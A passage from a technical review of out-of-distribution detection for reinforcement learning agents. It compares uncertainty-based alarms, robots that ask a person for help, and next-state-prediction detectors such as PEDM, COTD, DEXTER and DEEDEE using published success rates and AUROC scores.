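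The table compares GOAT with several other methods by success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs with 200 random goals per task. WGCSL is the weighted imitation method that GOAT builds on, without the ensemble. MSG+HER applies the pessimistic ensembles of Ghasemipour and colleagues to goal-conditioned tasks, choosing actions by the mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. DDPG+HER is the usual actor-critic method with hindsight replay and no pessimism.

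| Task | GOAT | WGCSL | MSG+HER | DDPG+HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, right (training side) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Reach, left | 99.0 | 97.8 | 85.6 | 73.8 |
| Reach, near (training range) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| Reach, far | 97.6 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 66.8 |
| Push, right to right (training side) | 95.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 60.1 |
| Push, right to left | 69.3 | 63.3 | 52.9 | 28.5 |
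| Push, left to right | 76.0 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 20.6 |
| Push, left to left | 61.1 | 47.7 | 38.8 | 27.0 |
| Push, near to near (training range) | 92.0 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 39.3 |
| Push, near to far | 70.3 | 67.0 | 58.4 | 30.5 |
| Push, far to near | 69.5 | 68.0 | 56.5 | 25.0 |
| Push, far to far | 50.8 | 51.1 | 41.7 | 18.0 |

Across all 17 unseen tasks, the uncertainty weight raised GOAT's average success rate from 63.4 to 67.9 per cent. This moderate gain depended on tuning. Yang and colleagues tried four values of w for each group of tasks, and the best value varied. A larger ensemble should estimate uncertainty better, but the average success rate didn't rise steadily with the number of networks. It was 64.0 per cent with two, 66.7 with three, 67.9 with five and 65.3 with seven.

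MSG+HER averaged 43.1 per cent on the unseen tasks, and Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism limits generalisation. Suppose, for example, that one push towards a new target has a mean value of −10 and a standard deviation of 3, while a worse push has a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting five standard deviations gives −25 and −22.5, so the agent picks the worse push because the networks' estimates of its value vary less.

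The results support this conclusion only in part. DDPG+HER, which uses no pessimism, averaged 23.7 per cent on the unseen tasks, and a pessimistic ensemble did much better. Raising the penalty from one standard deviation to five improved the average from 41.0 to 43.1 per cent, and only a penalty of seven reduced it, to 39.4. GOAT's large lead over MSG+HER may come mainly from imitation, since WGCSL, which uses no ensemble, also beat MSG+HER.

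### What an alarm would gain on unseen goals

We can use GOAT's success rates to estimate how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar goals would help. Suppose GOAT attempts 100 pushes on the right side of the table and 100 on the left, and the detector flags every push on the left and none on the right. About 39 of the flagged pushes would have failed, as would 4 of the others. The detector would catch 90 per cent of the failures, but 61 per cent of its warnings would interrupt pushes that would have succeeded. In the reaching task, 99 of its 100 warnings would be unnecessary.

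The same alarm becomes less useful as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues also trained a variant of GOAT with a different loss for the value networks, which raised the success rate on left-side pushes from 61.1 to 75.6 per cent. With this variant, only about a quarter of the warnings would prevent a failure, compared with about 61 per cent for MSG+HER, which fails on most left-side pushes. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of failure when the policy generalises well, even if the detector makes no mistakes about what is familiar.

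Yang and colleagues examined where the networks' disagreement was large, though they did not use it to flag goals. In a task where a point moves through a plane, they computed the standard deviation of five value networks' estimates for goals on a 21-by-21 grid, all from one starting position. The standard deviation was lower for goals in areas with many recorded arrivals. This is direct evidence that disagreement can reflect a lack of data about goals, though they judged the pattern from a map and the task is much simpler than pushing.

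This pattern appears to conflict with the maze results of Zhang and colleagues, where the networks agreed about distant goals. The difference may come from hindsight replay. For reaching and pushing, GOAT replaces the goal in every transition with a position reached later in the same recording. The networks therefore never train on failed attempts, and their training data contain no direct evidence that a goal cannot be reached. If the point-moving task used the same setting, this would help explain why disagreement was greatest where data were lacking. A separate ensemble trained only on replaced goals might therefore work better as an alarm for unfamiliar goals. This is untested, and such an ensemble would also be less able to recognise goals the agent has already failed to reach.

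In another check, the researchers ranked 10,000 samples by uncertainty weight and, within groups of 1,000, averaged the distance from the current position to the goal and the policy's error in reproducing the recorded actions. Both tended to be greater for samples with higher weights. The error is a sign of difficulty, so its link to the weight is useful for an alarm, but the link to distance is a complication because a long push can be entirely familiar. An alarm with a single threshold might therefore flag many long pushes and few short ones.

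### Asking a person for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, tested warnings on robots that hand control to a person. The robot first learns by imitating human demonstrations. It then works on its own, calls a person when it detects a problem, and later trains on the person's actions. It requests help in a state s if either of two measurements is too high:

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - Q(s, \pi(s)) > \beta$$

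The procedure measures novelty as the disagreement between the actions proposed by five policy networks, each trained on a resampled set of demonstrations. It computes the variance of the five proposals for each component of the action, such as movement along one axis, and averages these variances. It measures the risk of failure using an action value Q from a single network that learns the discounted probability of completing the task. The discount factor is 0.9999 and episodes in the main simulation last at most 175 steps. Discounting therefore lowers this value by less than 2 per cent, so Q is close to the plain probability of success.

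ThriftyDAgger therefore uses the level of an action value but not the width of its distribution. The risk estimate can flag a familiar but difficult state, such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg, where the five policies may agree on what to do. Hoque and colleagues trust this estimate only near states the network has trained on, and rely on novelty elsewhere. Their rule resembles the combination of mean and width suggested above for hopeless goals, but uses disagreement about actions instead of disagreement about values.

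Disagreement between policy networks and disagreement between value networks can lead to different decisions. Hoque and colleagues point out that a difference between the robot's action and a person's may be harmless when the gripper is moving through open space but serious when it is about to grasp something. The same should apply to differences between the actions proposed by policy networks. If five proposed movements through open space would all lead to success, well-trained value networks should all predict success. Using value disagreement could therefore avoid some needless requests, but the study doesn't include it as a comparison.

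The operator sets a budget for requests, and the procedure derives the thresholds from it. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its measurement over states the robot has already visited. To avoid switching back and forth, the robot resumes control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median of its earlier values.

In the main simulation, an arm had to pick up a ring from a random position and place it over a peg. Every method except plain imitation collected human corrections during 10,000 steps of training. The researchers then tested each trained policy with and without human help. The table also gives the number of requests for help in the 20 helped episodes and the share of actions in those episodes that the person took.

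| Reason for requesting help | Success alone | Success with help | Requests | Human share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73/100 | 20/20 | 27 | 20% |
| Novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 30 | 10% |
| Risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 12 | 6% |
| Predicted difference from the person's action (SafeDAgger) | 24/100 | 17/20 | 81 | 18% |
| The same, with longer interventions (LazyDAgger) | 48/100 | 11/20 | 30 | 11% |
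| A person watches and decides (HG-DAgger) | 57/100 | 20/20 | 23 | 14% |

Plain imitation succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts, even though it started with about 50 per cent more demonstrations. Using both measurements gave the best policy, so the requests produced useful training data. The helped episodes are weaker evidence about the warnings themselves, because the policy and the amount of help differ from row to row.

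The policies trained with only novelty or only risk are the fairest to compare, because each succeeded alone in 49 of 100 attempts. With human help, the novelty policy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the risk policy in 12 of 20. Novelty, measured as disagreement between policies, therefore seems to have been the more useful warning on this task, although it also led to more human actions. In a block-stacking simulation, novelty also appeared more useful for training. The policy succeeded alone in 52 of 100 attempts when trained with both measurements, 31 when trained without risk, and 8 when trained without novelty.

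These figures don't show which of the helped episodes would have failed without help, so they can't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The success rates do allow a rough estimate of how many requests it took to save each episode. ThriftyDAgger's policy would be expected to fail in about 5.4 of 20 episodes on its own. With 27 requests it failed in none, or about five requests per episode saved. When a person watched and decided when to intervene, the same calculation gives about 2.7 interventions per episode saved. Some episodes may have needed help more than once, so the extra requests weren't necessarily all false alarms, but the person's timing appears to have been better.

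The comparisons also lack a robot that asks for help at random, which was a strong baseline in the CoinRun experiments. On this task too, a person who takes over at a random moment could finish a difficult step.

The task also does not test unfamiliar goals, because the peg was always in the same place. The ring's starting positions were random in both training and testing. The novelty measurement had to detect when the robot drifted away from the demonstrations, which is an important source of failure. The rates of switching to human control were 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk, close to the budget of 1 per cent. These rates show that the thresholds controlled the person's workload, but they do not show whether the requests were correct.

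A study with ten participants measured the effect of interruptions more directly. Each person supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in 350 steps and made 7.9 requests, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 requests with LazyDAgger. Participants also found more matching pairs in the game with ThriftyDAgger, 33.0 compared with 20.9. The robots' policies started with the same data in both conditions, so the result favours ThriftyDAgger as a complete system for sharing a person's attention.

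Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on a physical surgical robot that had to guide a cable around four pegs using camera images. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for the policy trained with a person deciding when to intervene and none for plain imitation. When help was available, both policies trained with human corrections succeeded in all 15 attempts, averaging 0.4 interventions per attempt. ThriftyDAgger thus requested help about six times, when about three failures would be expected without help. So the warnings remained useful with real images and a real robot, although 15 attempts are too few to estimate an error rate.

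## Unfamiliar situations that leave the distribution narrow

A narrow distribution only means that the networks make similar predictions. They may do so in an unfamiliar situation because hindsight replay has led them all to predict that a goal is unreachable, because they trained on shared targets, or because they have all learned the same wrong goal. An ensemble can also miss unfamiliar situations even when its training has gone well. The networks may extrapolate in the same way, the new situation may closely resemble an old one, preprocessing may remove the difference, or the physics may change while the inputs stay the same.

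### Why exact inference can be confident far from the data

The argument for anchored ensembles is that they approximate Bayesian inference, which many researchers expect to be uncertain wherever data are lacking. D'Angelo and Henning argued in 2021 that even exact Bayesian inference doesn't have to be uncertain there, because the prior over functions determines the uncertainty far from the data.

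A Gaussian process makes the argument easy to follow because it allows exact inference. Its prior specifies a covariance k(x, x′) for every pair of inputs, which measures how much the function's value at one input reveals about its value at the other. After training, the variance at a new input x* is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}\big(K + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I\big)^{-1} k_*$$

Here k* lists the covariances between the new input and the training inputs, K contains the covariances among the training inputs, and σε² is the noise variance. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The formula doesn't include the training answers, so for a fixed prior and noise level, surprising answers can't widen the distribution. The reduction can be large at any distance from the data if the prior correlates the new input with the training inputs.

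Suppose an agent has measured the value of a push at 100 box positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, with a noise variance of 1, and must estimate the value at position 3. If the prior treats distant positions as unrelated, training leaves the standard deviation at position 3 unchanged. If the prior allows only straight lines through zero, with a slope variance of 1, the data reduce the standard deviation there from 3 to about 0.5.

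An engineer might also choose a periodic prior for a cube, with the value repeating every 90 degrees, because a cube looks the same after a quarter turn. The agent's uncertainty about the value would then be as low at an untried angle as at the matching familiar one. That low uncertainty is justified for a plain cube but not for one with a rubber side, even though the inference is exact in both cases.

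A neural network's architecture and the prior over its parameters together imply a prior over functions. Some common units output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. The Gaussian process equivalent to a wide network of such units extrapolates linearly, as Pearce and colleagues note, so disagreement between networks tends to keep growing with distance from the data. Units that level off at large inputs make each network's output nearly constant far from the data, so the disagreement levels off too. Anchoring reproduces the prior's uncertainty about parameters that the data don't constrain, but this helps an alarm only if that uncertainty is large in the unfamiliar states it should flag.

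Testing a prior on familiar data can't show whether it will produce enough uncertainty in unfamiliar states. For their regression benchmarks, Pearce and colleagues chose prior variances partly by how well a Gaussian process predicted held-out points from the same dataset. Two priors could do equally well on this test and still imply very different uncertainty about a target 20 cm above the table. A more useful check is to draw a few dozen untrained networks from the prior and compare each network's value for a raised target with its value for the spot directly below. If the two values are almost equal in every network, training on the lower target will also determine the value of the raised one, and the ensemble won't flag the raised target as unfamiliar.

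### Mild novelty

The Fashion MNIST experiment by Pearce and colleagues shows how much the degree of novelty matters. The anchored ensemble was at least 90 per cent confident about 63 per cent of familiar images and 45 per cent of images from the two missing classes, but only 0.6 per cent of images made of random noise. The table gives a fuller breakdown. Its last column assumes an alarm that goes off whenever no class reaches 90 per cent confidence.

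| Test images | At least 90% confident | Would set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar clothing | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| Sneakers (missing class) | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| Rotated clothing | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Trousers (missing class) | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Upside-down clothing | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| Photographs | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Clothing with inverted pixel values | 2.5% | 97.5% |

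For sneakers, this alarm would do little better than one that flagged 36.9 per cent of images at random. The difference of 5 percentage points is about the size of its standard error over the five runs. Pearce and colleagues also measured entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the classes and is higher when the ensemble is less certain. It averaged 0.33 for sneakers and 0.35 for familiar clothing, so by this measure the ensemble was no less certain about sneakers, which it had never trained on. The training set still contained sandals and ankle boots, and the networks probably agreed in classifying a sneaker as one of these.

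A slightly unfamiliar target in a pushing task can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the networks extrapolate in straight lines, so the standard deviation of their values grows in proportion to the target's distance from the centre of the training square. For a target 18 cm from the centre, 3 cm beyond the edge, the variance is then 1.44 times what it is at the edge. With five networks and a threshold that flags 1 per cent of targets at the edge, the alarm would flag the 18 cm target only about 6 per cent of the time. It would flag a target 45 cm from the centre 83 per cent of the time.

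Failing to flag the nearer target may do no harm if the arm can still push the box there. A confident value for a slightly unfamiliar goal is often right, whereas a classifier with no sneaker class is wrong whenever it confidently labels a sneaker. But a small change can make a task impossible. If the target is 6 cm above its usual height, the arm can never push the box to within 5 cm of it, which is the threshold for success.

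### Inputs that hide the change

Preprocessing can turn two different scenes into the same input, and the distribution then has the same width for both, whatever the prior or the number of networks. Relative coordinates do this in the earlier example, where the whole scene is moved across the table. Clipping, which replaces any input beyond a limit with the limit itself, can do the same.

Suppose the training code rescales each input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then clips it to the range from −5 to 5. Box positions spread evenly over a 30 cm range have a standard deviation of 8.7 cm, so the limits lie 43 cm from the centre. A box 45 cm from the centre and a faulty reading 2 m from it both become 5. Training positions reach only about 1.7, so the networks' predictions can still differ at an input of 5, but moving the box farther away can't make them differ more. Clipping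 to the lowest and highest values in the training data would be much worse, because a box far outside the square would then give the networks the same input as one at its edge.

An input that never varied in training, such as target height when all targets were at table height, has a standard deviation of zero, so the code has to substitute some minimum to avoid dividing by zero. With a minimum of 1 cm, targets 6 cm and 60 cm above the usual height are both clipped to 5. With a minimum of 10 cm, a target 20 cm above it becomes 2, only just beyond the range of the other familiar inputs. The choice of minimum can therefore affect whether the ensemble reacts.

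Code that keeps updating its means and standard deviations after training also makes a lasting change gradually look normal. An engineer should freeze these statistics and compare the raw readings with their training ranges before rescaling. For FetchPush, that takes 28 range checks per step. The checks would catch a box far outside the square but not an unusual combination of readings that are each within range.

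### A waxed table

A change in physics can leave even the raw inputs the same, as on the waxed table described earlier. Suppose the wax lowers the friction coefficient between the box and the table from 0.5 to 0.1. At the start of an episode, the box is at rest and the gripper isn't touching it, so all 28 numbers match an ordinary training scene and the distribution is exactly as wide as on the unwaxed table. While the gripper pushes steadily, the inputs still differ little between the two tables, because the box moves at about the gripper's speed on both.

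The difference appears when the gripper stops. A box moving at speed v slides a further v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table gives the results for v = 0.5 m/s.

| | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sliding distance | 2.5 cm | 12.7 cm |
| Total sliding time | 0.10 s | 0.51 s |
| Speed after one step (0.04 s) | 0.30 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
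| Distance covered in that step | 1.6 cm | 1.9 cm |

If the agent aimed for the centre of the target, the box overshoots it by 10 cm. Part of the way through the slide, the box is 4.6 cm from where the gripper stopped and still moving at 0.4 m/s. On the unwaxed table, it would take a push at about 0.8 m/s, rather than 0.5 m/s, to produce this state. If the agent made such faster pushes in training, the state is familiar and the distribution can stay narrow. The networks then all predict that the box will stop within another 1.6 cm, but it will slide another 8.2 cm.

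A detector that predicts the next state has an advantage here. One step after the gripper stops, it would predict a speed of 0.30 m/s, but the measured speed would be 0.46 m/s. It can't give a warning before the first slide, though, because its predictions are correct until then.

### Detectors that predict the next state

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector of this kind, called PEDM. It works in four steps:

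1. The trained agent performs its task for 50 familiar episodes, and 90 per cent of the data goes into training the detector.
2. Five networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each trains on a resampled dataset and outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the state.
3. At each step of a new episode, the detector draws 200 predictions from each network, or 1,000 in total.
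4. After the action, it computes the mean squared error of each prediction. The smallest error is the score.

Using the smallest error means a transition counts as familiar if any prediction came close, so ordinary randomness is less likely to cause a false alarm.

The researchers tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks. Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object, is the closest to FetchPush. The researchers introduced disturbances by changing the mass of the robot's parts, scaling or shifting its actions, adding noise to them, or applying a constant force to its body. Minor disturbances changed the original values by 1 per cent and severe ones by up to 100 per cent. The table gives AUROC scores averaged over the kinds of disturbance.

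| Signal | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM), severe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Variance of the same predictions, severe | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded transitions, severe | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error (PEDM), minor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

PEDM could hardly detect the minor disturbances, but these reduced the agent's reward by at most 1 per cent, so missing them would have done little harm. The nearest-neighbour method in the third row matched PEDM on one task and came close on Pusher, so a learned model of the physics isn't always necessary, though it was clearly better on the other two tasks.

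The second row is the most relevant to ensembles of value networks. The networks' predictions were wrong after a severe disturbance, but on two tasks their variance was no better than guessing at detecting it. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often made similar mistakes with too much confidence, which would be a case of shared extrapolation. A simpler explanation is that the variance depends only on the current state and action, so if both are familiar, the networks can make similar, correct predictions of what would have happened in training. Detecting the change in physics requires the observed outcome, which a value distribution computed before the action doesn't take into account.

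The comparison didn't include value uncertainty itself. Haider and colleagues left out UBOOD, the classifier by Sedlmeier and colleagues, because it works only with discrete actions.

Prediction error needs a threshold too, and the best rule for setting it varied by task. Using the largest error on the held-out familiar data gave an F1 score of 0.92 on CartPole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. Using the average error gave 0.62 on CartPole and 0.83 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's longer episodes produced more held-out steps, which made an extreme error more likely and pushed the maximum too high.

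### Familiar states with unlikely outcomes

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, proposed a definition that covers both unfamiliar states and changed physics. When an agent moves from state s₁ to state s₂ under its policy Π, the transition is out-of-distribution if

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\Big) > \delta$$

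Here T_t is the transition probabilities the agent experienced in training, and δ is a tolerance. The definition compares the state the agent reaches with the average outcome in training. A waxed table meets the definition because the box ends up somewhere it normally wouldn't.

The researchers contrast this definition with value variance. A value-based detector misses an out-of-distribution situation when the transition is unlikely but the variance is low, as on the waxed table. When a likely transition has high variance, they count the step as familiar and attribute the variance to an unfamiliar state further ahead. An alarm at that step would be false by their definition, but it could be a useful early warning.

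Their definition also deliberately includes transitions with very random outcomes, even if the agent has practised them often. The sticky patch in the earlier example would count as out-of-distribution because neither outcome matches the average. Flagging it would be a false alarm for a system meant to detect a lack of experience.

The detector, COTD, uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Given the old state, each of these networks compresses the new state into a short code and then reconstructs the new state. Reconstruction tends to be accurate only for transitions that were common in training. The researchers sort the reconstruction errors on familiar transitions from smallest to largest and set the threshold a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector flags a transition if all five errors exceed the threshold.

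Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, but it also produces many false alarms. With δ = 0.05, each network's error exceeds the threshold on 95 per cent of familiar transitions. The detector would flag 77 per cent of familiar transitions if the five errors were independent and 95 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. The researchers acknowledge this problem and use several networks partly to reduce the false alarm rate.

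The guarantee also assumes that errors on unfamiliar transitions are at least as large as those on familiar ones, because the threshold is set from familiar transitions alone. This is plausible but not certain, since a network may happen to reconstruct a new transition well. Even under this assumption, the detection rate could be as low as 77 per cent if the five errors were independent. Familiar data are better suited to limiting the false alarm rate.

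The experiments are still useful because they include a detector based on value uncertainty. Prashant and colleagues tested unfamiliar states by comparing common states with rarely visited ones, such as those with high speeds. They tested changed physics by drawing parameters such as gravity and mass at random, and they also disturbed the agent's actions. The table averages their AUROC scores over four tasks (LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and CartPole). A dash means they didn't report a score because the detector wasn't designed for that test.

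| Detector | Unfamiliar states | Changed physics | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTD (reconstruction error) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PEDM (prediction error) | – | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| UBOOD (uncertainty, using dropout) | 0.83 | 0.56 | – |

Uncertainty detected unfamiliar states about as well as reconstruction error did, but it was not much better than guessing at detecting changed physics, and on Ant it scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing. This is expected from the waxed-table example. UBOOD used dropout here, which was much weaker than bootstrap heads in the experiments by Sedlmeier and colleagues, so an anchored ensemble might score higher on unfamiliar states. It would still miss a change in physics at the first step after the change. No detector could have scored perfectly on changed physics, because some of the random parameters must have been close to their training values.

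### Disturbances that last

A next-state predictor can miss a fault that changes slowly. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most earlier tests added noise that was independent from step to step, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes the same kind of error in a whole series of readings. They generate lasting noise with an autoregressive process, in which each noise value depends on an earlier one:

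$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If the fresh noise ε has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the error in the box's position builds up to a standard deviation of 3.2 cm but changes by only about 1 cm from one step to the next. Independent errors of the same size would change by about 4.5 cm. A detector that compares each step with the previous one therefore receives less than a quarter of the signal, even though the agent is just as wrong about where the box is.

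Nasvytis and colleagues add the noise either to the agent's observations or to the state itself, which changes the physics. Their detector, DEXTER, takes a window of recent readings for each input and computes several hundred statistics, such as the median and the number of peaks, instead of making predictions. It passes the statistics to an isolation forest, which scores how easily random splits separate a case from the rest of the data. A second version adds up the scores over time, so many slightly unusual steps can trigger the alarm.

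Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the several hundred statistics to two. For each input, their detector computes the mean over a window of ten readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the other nine:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10} - x_i)^2\Big)$$

The mean responds to a lasting shift, and the similarity responds to a change in the short-term pattern. The researchers fix s at 1.5 and tune σ on separate episodes. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

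The researchers compared all three detectors on the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. Light noise lowered the agent's reward by 1 per cent, medium noise by 25 per cent and strong noise by 50 per cent. The noise at each step depended on either the previous step or the one before that. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across these settings.

| Task and disturbance | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
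|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, observations | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Reacher, observations, noise from previous step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Reacher, observations, noise from two steps before | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.77–0.80 |
| CartPole, state | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Reacher, state | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.70–0.87 |

PEDM performed close to chance in most of these settings, as Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted for detectors based on prediction error. The second and third rows fit their argument less well. Noise that depends on the step before last can jump freely between neighbouring steps, so PEDM should have detected it more easily, but detected it less well. None of the detectors used value uncertainty, so the results don't show how an ensemble of value networks would respond to lasting noise.

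### A detector that only tells the time

The high scores of the window-based detectors may have another cause. Aljaafari and colleagues also tested DEEDEE on the disturbances from Haider and colleagues, and it scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten settings on Pusher. It did as well on disturbances of 1 per cent as on severe ones. This is suspicious because Haider and colleagues found that the minor disturbances barely affected the agent, and PEDM averaged only 0.58 on them in Pusher.

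In these tests, the disturbance begins at a random step and lasts until the end of the episode. Steps before it count as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, so late steps are much more likely to be unfamiliar. If every starting step is equally likely and all the episodes are pooled, a detector that outputs only the step number gets an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. An arm usually reaches towards the object early in an episode and stays near it later, so how late it is in the episode can be inferred from the average reading over a window. DEEDEE may therefore be measuring how far the episode has progressed.

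Haider and colleagues encountered the reverse problem. On CartPole, detectors that measured how rare a state was scored between 0.23 and 0.29 for minor disturbances, far below chance. The short movement at the start of each episode was rarer in the data than anything that followed, so the detectors gave their highest rarity scores before the disturbance began. The width of a value distribution could mislead in the same way, because values and their spread both tend to change as the box approaches its target.

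Mittag and colleagues avoid the problem in OOD-RL-Bench by comparing detector scores after a disturbance starts with scores at the same time steps in undisturbed episodes, so a detector using only the step number would get an AUROC of 0.5. They test eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance, using a deep Q-learning agent on LunarLander. They edit recorded episodes to add faults in the observations, but run new episodes for changes to the actions or the physics, because the agent's reaction affects what happens next.

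Several detectors accurately recognised corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. Delay is hard for almost any detector to recognise because each late reading is a real reading from a familiar state, and each pair of successive readings is a real transition. The only error is that the detector pairs the transition with an action the agent chose later. During a steady push, successive actions are nearly the same, so even this mismatch almost disappears. A value ensemble would also receive ordinary states, so it could give narrow distributions throughout.

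None of the eight detectors uses value uncertainty. One measures disagreement within an ensemble, but its networks predict the next state. The benchmark accepts new detectors through a common interface, and its agent already learns action values, so adding an ensemble of value networks would be a natural extension. This would show whether the distribution still widens when the scoring doesn't reward a detector for tracking elapsed time.

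### What next-state predictors miss

Prediction error has the same weakness as disagreement about the next state. The target doesn't affect how the box moves, so neither signal rises if only the target is unfamiliar. A next-state predictor may also generalise well to a new part of the table, where boxes slide as usual, so its error may stay low even though the policy has never trained there.

Contact also makes detection difficult. A box barely moves until the gripper touches it and then speeds up abruptly, so an error of a few millimetres in the predicted moment of contact can cause a large error in the predicted speed. With a threshold high enough to tolerate such errors, a small change in friction may go undetected. Haider and colleagues also limited their study to tasks where the agent observes the full state and no effect takes many steps to appear.

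The value networks could provide a partial check on transitions themselves. Suppose they all value a push at −4.8, which means that five penalised steps remain. After one step, the value should be about −3.9. If the box slides past the target on a waxed table, the new scene may still look familiar, and the networks may all value it at −12. With a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the push was then worth about −12.8, so the original estimate was off by 8 even though the distribution was narrow both before and after the push. An alarm could track this error, which Q-learning reduces during training.

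Such a check would need no separate model of the physics, and it would ignore changes that don't affect the task. But it would also react to ordinary bad luck and to badly learned values in familiar states. The comparisons by Haider, Prashant, Aljaafari and their colleagues don't include this check.
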